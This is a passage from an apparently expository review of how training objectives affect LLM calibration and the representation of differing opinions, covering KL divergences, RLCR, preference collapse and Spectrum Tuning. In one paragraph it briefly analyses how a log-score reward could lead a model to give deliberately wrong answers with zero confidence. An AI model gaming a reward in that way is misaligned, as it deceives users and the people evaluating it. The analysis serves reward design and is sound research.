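Choosing the divergence by token could help, since a good teacher usually concentrates its probability on one option for a fact and spreads it over several for phrasing. But a teacher that hasn't learned a date may divide its probability evenly among four years, which gives an entropy of 1.39, the same as for four equally good ways to begin a sentence. The threshold of 0.8 would add forward KL in both cases, so the student would learn to keep three wrong years along with the right one. Telling the cases apart would require completing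 the answer from each option and checking whether the meaning changes, and doing this at every high-entropy token would take a lot of compute.

Pseudo-rewards can also differ greatly in scale when a training batch mixes values of α. In the earlier example with two proofs, the neglected proof received a pseudo-reward of 10 at α = 0 and 0.003 at α = 0.999. Without rescaling, prompts with many acceptable answers could dominate the updates. Even with rescaling, no value of α would restore acceptable answers that the reward has almost removed from the target.

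## Calibration and the representation of differing views

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) describes a patient with a fever and pain in the lower right abdomen, who might have appendicitis or a kidney stone. A model that names each illness half the time covers both. But if 80% of such patients have appendicitis, a doctor who relied on the model's probabilities would overestimate the chance of a kidney stone. Opinions raise the same problem. If 60% of a town's residents want to close a street to cars and 40% don't, a model that argues for closure 98% of the time still produces both views but badly misstates how common each is.

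### Why forward KL rewards honest probabilities

A scoring rule grades a forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. The logarithmic score is −log of the probability that the forecast gave to whatever happened, so lower is better. If outcomes occur with frequencies p and a model gives them probabilities q, the average score is

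Σ p(y) · (−log q(y)) = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

The entropy H(p) does not depend on the model, so minimising the average score means minimising the forward KL from the true frequencies to the model's probabilities, which is zero when the two are equal.

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one has a different optimum. Suppose a model is given many questions it cannot tell apart, and answer A is right for 70% of them and answer B is right for the other 30%.

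| Probability the model gives to A | Expected log score (lower is better) | Expected 0-or-1 reward (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 | 0.70 |

The log score is highest when the model gives A the honest probability of 0.7, while the reward keeps rising until the model always answers A. A KL penalty only moderates this effect. If the reference model also gives A 70%, the target distribution under the usual reverse KL penalty at β = 0.1 gives it 99.2%.

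Reverse KL from the model to the true frequencies would also be lowest at 0.7. But computing it requires the true frequency of every answer the model might give, and a dataset usually records only one outcome per question. The log score needs only that outcome, so forward KL is the practical choice for learning calibrated probabilities.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, use this argument to explain why pretraining and supervised fine-tuning favour calibration while reinforcement learning works against it. DPO's loss is also a logarithmic score, but it scores predictions about which of two answers people prefer, so it gives no incentive for honest probabilities on the answers themselves. The argument for fine-tuning also depends on representative data. If 30% of the pages that mention a myth repeat it as fact, a model trained on them with forward KL learns to repeat it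 30% of the time.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

For a multiple-choice question, the probabilities a model gives the tokens A, B, C and D can serve as a measure of its confidence. This works less well after a chain of reasoning, because the model has usually settled on an answer by then and copies it out with near certainty. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) found that answer-token probabilities were too high by about 36 percentage points on one set of questions. Counting how often the model reaches the same answer in separate attempts avoids the problem, but it requires many attempts.

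One can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This number is part of the text the model generates, so the model could answer the example above with "appendicitis, 80% confident" every time and be perfectly calibrated even though its answers never vary.

Xie and colleagues combine the two approaches by asking the model whether its own answer is correct and comparing the probabilities of the tokens "Yes" and "No". If these are 0.6 and 0.2, the confidence is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The choice of method can change how well calibrated a model appears. Damani and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tian and others in which RLHF-trained models were better calibrated in their stated confidence than in their token probabilities.

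A model can have a low calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, without being useful. As Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, a model that gives each of four options 25% on every question has zero calibration error and 25% accuracy. Many studies therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means confidence carries no information about which answers are right.

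### Calibration after preference training and reinforcement learning

Xiao, Hou and colleagues attribute overconfidence after RLHF and DPO to the preference pairs. Training pushes the preferred answer's probability well above the share of people who preferred it. On multiple-choice questions, the model then puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not it is correct. The aligned models in their study had calibration errors of 14.2% to 20.1%. Further fine-tuning on questions from the relevant field, in some versions with an added calibration term, cut the errors to between 2.4% and 6.5%.

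They also argue that calibration and accuracy conflict above a critical accuracy, which they define as the highest accuracy a perfectly calibrated model can reach. The definition of calibration does not force such a conflict for the model's top answer, because a model that is right 70% of the time could keep all its answers and give each one 70% confidence. Any conflict must come from limits on the model or its training.

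Xie and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO on the same data, starting from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whose original training had ended with reinforcement learning. Across seven tasks, supervised fine-tuning cut the calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879, while GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable. The training data covered the same seven tasks, including the yes-or-no question about the model's own answers, so the result may not extend to unfamiliar tasks. Fine-tuning on the original school mathematics solutions lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, but fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions raised it to 94.6%.

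Damani and colleagues studied the confidence models state after training on verifiable rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA without a KL penalty. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and the researchers removed some of the necessary paragraphs to create uncertainty. RLCR is their method. The last two columns show averages over six other datasets.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other tasks: accuracy | Other tasks: calibration error |
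|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| 0-or-1 reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| 0-or-1 reward, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After training with the 0-or-1 reward, the model's calibration error was almost exactly 1 minus its accuracy on both sets of tasks, and its AUROC was 0.50. A model that always claimed 100% confidence would get the same figures. The trained model's calibration error on HotpotQA fell during training because its accuracy rose towards the confidence it was already stating. On the other tasks, where accuracy barely changed, the error grew.

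### Rewarding stated confidence

RLCR stands for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes an answer followed by a confidence q. With c = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)².

The squared term is the Brier score, another proper scoring rule. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward simplifies to

p² − (q − p)².

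The second term is zero when the model's stated confidence equals p, the probability that its answer is correct. The remaining term, p², is largest for the answer most likely to be correct, so maximizing the objective does not require sacrificing accuracy for calibration.

The logarithmic score would not have this property. If the model honestly stated its probability p of being right, its expected reward would be p minus the entropy of a p-to-(1 − p) split, or 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 at p = 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0, so the model would do better by giving one whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that bounded scoring rules such as the Brier score avoid this, given enough weight on correctness. The logarithmic score is safe in supervised training because the model does not choose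 which answer it will be scored on.

In mathematics, RLCR cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 72.7% compared with 72.9%. RLCR models also write an analysis of their uncertainty before giving a number, but most of the benefit came from the reward. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's calibration error was only 0.09 without the analysis. Adding the analysis to the model trained with the 0-or-1 reward reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

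Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, doubt that one reward should train both accuracy and calibration. They argue that the gradients for the two objectives conflict. Their method separates the objectives, matches GRPO's accuracy and improves calibration. A conflict between the gradients is compatible with Damani and colleagues' proof, which describes the best possible policy rather than how training moves towards it.

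Reinforcement learning can also fail to teach calibration because it rewards only the numbers the model samples. If a model always outputs "95%", it gets no signal that "40%" would have earned a higher reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds a supervised stage before reinforcement learning to teach the model to use a wide range of confidence levels, and reports better calibration on 16 benchmarks. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reads confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens instead of sampling a number. Training can adjust that probability directly through the gradient.

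RLCR still favours the single most likely answer. It can train a model to report its chance of being right accurately without making its answers more varied, so good calibration is not evidence that a model covers the range of acceptable answers.

### Several answers in one response

Puri and colleagues extend both kinds of reward to lists. The model reasons once, then gives three different answers, and the reward counts how many are correct. A second version also has the model state its confidence in each answer and subtracts the average Brier score from the reward.

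They compared these models with ones trained to give a single answer, which they sampled three times each. The table shows the versions without confidence scores. The coverage score rises with the number of correct answers in a set of three, but its scale differs between benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Benchmark | Coverage: single-answer training | Coverage: multi-answer training | One answer right: single-answer training | First answer right: multi-answer training |
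|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 0.62 | 0.79 | 50% | 42% |
| HotpotQA with missing paragraphs | 0.17 | 0.27 | 19% | 19% |
| Short Python programs | 0.98 | 1.35 | 29% | 49% |

In diagnosis, the model found more of the plausible illnesses, but its first answer was correct less often. The large gain in Python partly reflects a weak comparison, because the untrained model already scored 34% when asked for three programs. Listing three diagnoses together took 56% as many tokens as giving them in three separate responses.

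When a response lists several acceptable answers, the policy can put all its probability on that one list without losing any of the answers in it. A mode-seeking divergence is then much less of a threat to coverage. Listing works for diagnoses and short programs, which are short enough to fit in one response, but less well for novels.

With the Brier term, the calibration error for the first diagnosis was 0.01, compared with 0.34 for single-answer training on a 0-or-1 reward. But on the HotpotQA questions, the error was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for RLCR with one answer. The model tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%, leaving almost none for the possibility that all three answers were wrong, even though the right answer was in the list less than 30% of the time.

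### When extra entropy becomes under-confidence

Spreading probability more widely improves calibration only while a model is overconfident. Suppose a model gives its top choice 95% on a set of four-option questions and is right 95% of the time. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers its confidence to about 72%. The top choice is still right 95% of the time, so the model is underconfident by 23 points. Sampled answers are right only about 68% of the time. Slocum and colleagues improved calibration by giving entropy more weight, but they started from an overconfident DPO model.

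The extra entropy that forward KL produces in a weak student is appropriate, because the student has learned less than its teacher. Zucchet and Linderman showed that such a student's entropy equals its average log loss on the teacher's text, so the average log score implied by its own probabilities matches the one it gets. When reverse KL pushes entropy below the teacher's, the student's probabilities imply a better score than it gets. An entropy bonus can make them imply a worse one. These are averages, so the same student can still be overconfident in some contexts and underconfident in others.

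Under-confidence causes practical problems. Xie and colleagues built a system that looked up documents only when the model's confidence in its answer to a trivia question was low. The system gained 95% of the possible improvement in accuracy with 58% of the lookups. An under-confident model would look up documents for questions it could already answer correctly, so the system would save fewer lookups.

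Even a perfectly calibrated model is less accurate when users receive random samples than when they receive its most probable answer. In the earlier example, where A is right 70% of the time, a model that samples A with probability 0.7 is right 58% of the time, while one that always answers A is right 70% of the time. For short answers, a developer can keep the calibrated probabilities and always show the most probable answer. For long solutions, the model's probability for a result is spread over many chains of reasoning, so finding the most probable result requires sampling repeatedly and choosing the most common result.

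### Three ways to represent disagreement

When people disagree about values, there may be no right answer for confidence to track. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways for a model to represent differing views. For the question of whether to close the street to cars, they would look like this:

- **Overton pluralism:** one reply sets out all the reasonable views, such as those of shopkeepers, cyclists and disabled residents. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that a society considers acceptable.
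- **Steerable pluralism:** the model argues from a requested viewpoint, for example that of a shopkeeper who depends on deliveries.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each view as often as a chosen population holds it, so about 60 of 100 replies favour closure.

The choice between mode-seeking and mass-covering divergences matters most for distributional pluralism, which requires a model to spread probability correctly across replies. A model could satisfy Overton pluralism by giving the same balanced reply every time, and steerable pluralism by giving one good reply for each requested viewpoint.

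The three also suit different uses. Overton pluralism suits advice, where a person benefits from seeing several considerations. Distributional pluralism suits simulated surveys, but it would be a poor fit for customer support, where two people with the same problem should not get different answers by chance. Current methods may also produce Overton pluralism more easily than the other two. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites the view that ordinary alignment is compatible with Overton pluralism because longer replies tend to include several perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train for it directly, so that one small model can give several views without separate models for different communities.

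Distributional pluralism suffers more. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero for identical distributions, to compare models' answers to international survey questions with those of real respondents. For Llama 2 13B, the distance from US respondents was 0.37 before alignment and 0.53 after, and the distance from Japanese respondents rose from 0.40 to 0.55. The distance between the US and Japanese respondents was 0.26, about half the aligned model's distance from the US respondents. The distance from real respondents also rose for nearly every other pair of pre- and post-alignment models. The exception was GPT-3 on a personality questionnaire, where it was unclear whether the two versions were the same model before and after alignment.

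### How 60% becomes 98%

Part of this loss follows from the training objective. Reward modeling usually assumes, as DPO does, that the gap between two rewards equals the log-odds of people's preference. If 60% of people prefer A to B, the gap is log(60/40), or about 0.41. When the reference model gives both answers the same probability, the usual reverse KL penalty raises these odds to the power 1/β, as in Slocum and colleagues' 80/20 example. At β = 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so A gets 98.3% of the probability. The minority view almost disappears even though the reward model has learned the split perfectly, and even if the policy matches its target exactly.

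Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call this kind of disappearance preference collapse and focus on a second cause, a lopsided reference model. At β = 1, a uniform reference gives A the correct 60%. But if the reference favours B by 99 to 1, the target gives A only 1.5%, even though most people prefer it.

They also show that other f-divergence penalties leave the bias in place. With a uniform reference and β = 0.1, a forward penalty gives A about 89%, which is closer to 60% than the reverse penalty's 98% but still well above it. At β = 1 the forward penalty gives 59.8%, so in this example the strength of the penalty matters much more than its direction.

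In their experiments, the reference model usually gave nearly all the relative probability to one of two randomly sampled answers, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suggest that length may be responsible, since each additional token lowers an answer's probability. If so, the imbalance partly reflects the answers' lengths rather than the views they express.

### A regulariser that matches preferences

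Xiao, Li and colleagues looked for a term R that would make the policy reproduce the reward model's proportions. The policy maximises

Σ π(y) · [r(y) + R(π(y))],

where π(y) is its probability for answer y and r(y) is the reward. They want the solution to be π(y) = e^r(y) / Σ e^r, which gives 60% and 40% in the example. The derivation has four steps:

1. At the optimum, moving a little probability between answers cannot help, so r(y) + R(π) + π · R′(π) is the same constant for every answer.
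2. The desired solution means that r(y) = log π(y) plus a constant. Substituting this gives R(π) + π · R′(π) = −log π + constant.
3. The left side is the derivative of π · R(π). Integrating both sides and dividing by π gives R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.
4. Averaged over the policy, the terms with C₁ and C₂ do not depend on the policy, so they can be dropped.

The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, so the objective is expected reward plus entropy, with an entropy weight of exactly 1 and no reference model. Maximising it is the same as minimising reverse KL from the policy to the population's preferences. Although reverse KL is known as mode-seeking, it gives proportional representation here because the target already has the right proportions and the derivation assumes that the policy can match it.

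Without a reference model, however, nothing keeps the policy's output in normal language. In a test on OPT-1.3B, a small language model, perplexity (the effective number of choices per token) rose from about 7 under standard RLHF to more than 2,300, and the text was unreadable. Xiao, Li and colleagues therefore use the entropy term only for answers whose probability under the reference model is above a threshold, and apply the usual KL penalty to the rest.

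The measure of success was the divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's, rather than people's, on pairs of sampled answers. With Llama 2 7B, this divergence fell from 2.23 under standard RLHF to 1.57 under the alternative method, and with OPT-1.3B it fell from 1.16 to 0.68. For Llama, perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6, and the average answer grew from 108 to 254 tokens. The reported entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, so by that measure the text did not become more varied as the match improved.

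Like MARA's target, this one applies to strings rather than views. Suppose 60% of people prefer any argument for closing the street to any argument against it, and there are 100 ways to phrase the argument for closure but only 10 ways to phrase the argument against. The formula gives each phrasing its own share, so the argument for closure gets 94% of the total.

Nash learning, an alternative introduced in 2023, uses direct comparisons between answers instead of a reward model. A reward model cannot represent a cycle in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that such cycles are very likely under mild assumptions. Nash learning treats alignment as a game and trains a policy to produce answers that people prefer to those of any rival policy. The optimal policy mixes several answers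 unless one answer beats all the others. In the 60/40 example, A beats its only rival, so the optimal policy would always choose A. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) proves that no smooth payoff in this kind of game can match preferences exactly.

### Which questions and whose proportions

A population's answers include its mistakes and prejudices, and a distributionally pluralistic model would reproduce them in proportion. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues suggest excluding unreasonable answers first and matching proportions only among the rest. This deals with extreme cases but requires someone to decide which answers are reasonable. If the window in Overton pluralism is too wide, a fringe view can look as well supported as a mainstream one. They also suggest stating how much support each view has, although current models do this poorly.

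A model's answers to a factual question should not vary to match the spread of people's beliefs. If 30% of people wrongly believe that a vaccine causes an illness, a model should not say so in 30% of its replies. Xiao, Li and colleagues restrict preference matching to prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on personal opinion. If a user asks "How many people think this vaccine causes the illness?", the model should answer "about 30%" every time. A model can represent a split in opinion by reporting it, which requires good calibration but no variety between replies.

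A related objection is that each user usually sees only one reply. A person who asks whether to close the street and gets the minority view by chance does not see the town's range of opinion. For that person, an Overton-style reply is better. Distributional pluralism is useful when someone reads many replies together, as in a simulated survey, or when a model answers so many people that favoring one view could influence public debate.

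The hardest choice is which population to match. The US and Japanese respondents gave different answers, and the choice of divergence does not determine which group should be the target. Many open-ended questions have no survey data. Even with the 25 ratings per answer that Jiang and colleagues collected, an estimated share of 60% would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

Ordinary preference training matches a majority of whichever raters the developer hired, so a developer who doesn't state a population has still chosen one. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues recommend naming the population openly. They also propose benchmarks that model each member of a representative jury separately and then combine their ratings with a stated rule. The rule could favour the highest average satisfaction or the least satisfied member. People can then dispute who is on the jury and which rule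 is used.

### Training on distributions of opinion

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) makes the population part of the prompt. It uses a collection of more than 90 tasks with varied answers, including survey responses, personal preferences, poems and random draws. Each training example starts with a description, for example of the group of people answering, followed by several answers in random order. The model learns to predict each answer with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, and minimizing this loss also minimizes forward KL to the data.

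For the first answer, the model has only the description, so it does best by matching the group's distribution of answers. For later answers, it can also use the answers it has already seen. The model trains on the data only once, because repeated passes could teach it to memorise particular answers instead of the distribution behind them.

The researchers tuned three base models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on seven new datasets. Spectrum Tuning matched the target distributions better than the base models in 10 of the 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one. The table shows the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the correct distribution for Gemma 3 12B on four of the datasets, where lower is better.

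| Dataset | Base model | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| International opinion surveys | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Personality questionnaire | 0.126 | 0.347 | 0.083 |
| Film review ratings | 0.032 | 0.134 | 0.032 |
| Random draws from an urn | 0.071 | 0.185 | 0.021 |

Spectrum Tuning also improved calibration on individual viewpoints. In one test, the model was given some of a person's answers to the World Values Survey and predicted others. Gemma's calibration error was 0.015 for the base model, 0.223 after instruction tuning and 0.006 after Spectrum Tuning.

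The data mattered more than the loss. Training with the same loss and format on questions that mostly test knowledge and ability gave an average divergence of 0.111, worse than the base models' 0.083. An equally small sample of the varied tasks gave 0.086, and the full collection gave 0.069. Forward KL trains a model to match the spread of answers in its data, so examples with one right answer teach it to produce a narrow range of answers. Starting from instruction-tuned models also gave 0.069, which suggests that the damage from instruction tuning is largely reversible.

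Spectrum-tuned models performed about as well as their base models on standard tests with one correct answer, but generally worse than instruction-tuned models. They also often ignored specific requests, such as a limit of five words. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues raise the possibility that developers will need one model to give the best single reply and another to match a distribution, because the two goals conflict so strongly. Their tests of distribution matching used only questions with two to seven possible answers. Matching the range of opinion in full-length essays would be harder, because researchers would first have to decide which essays express the same view.
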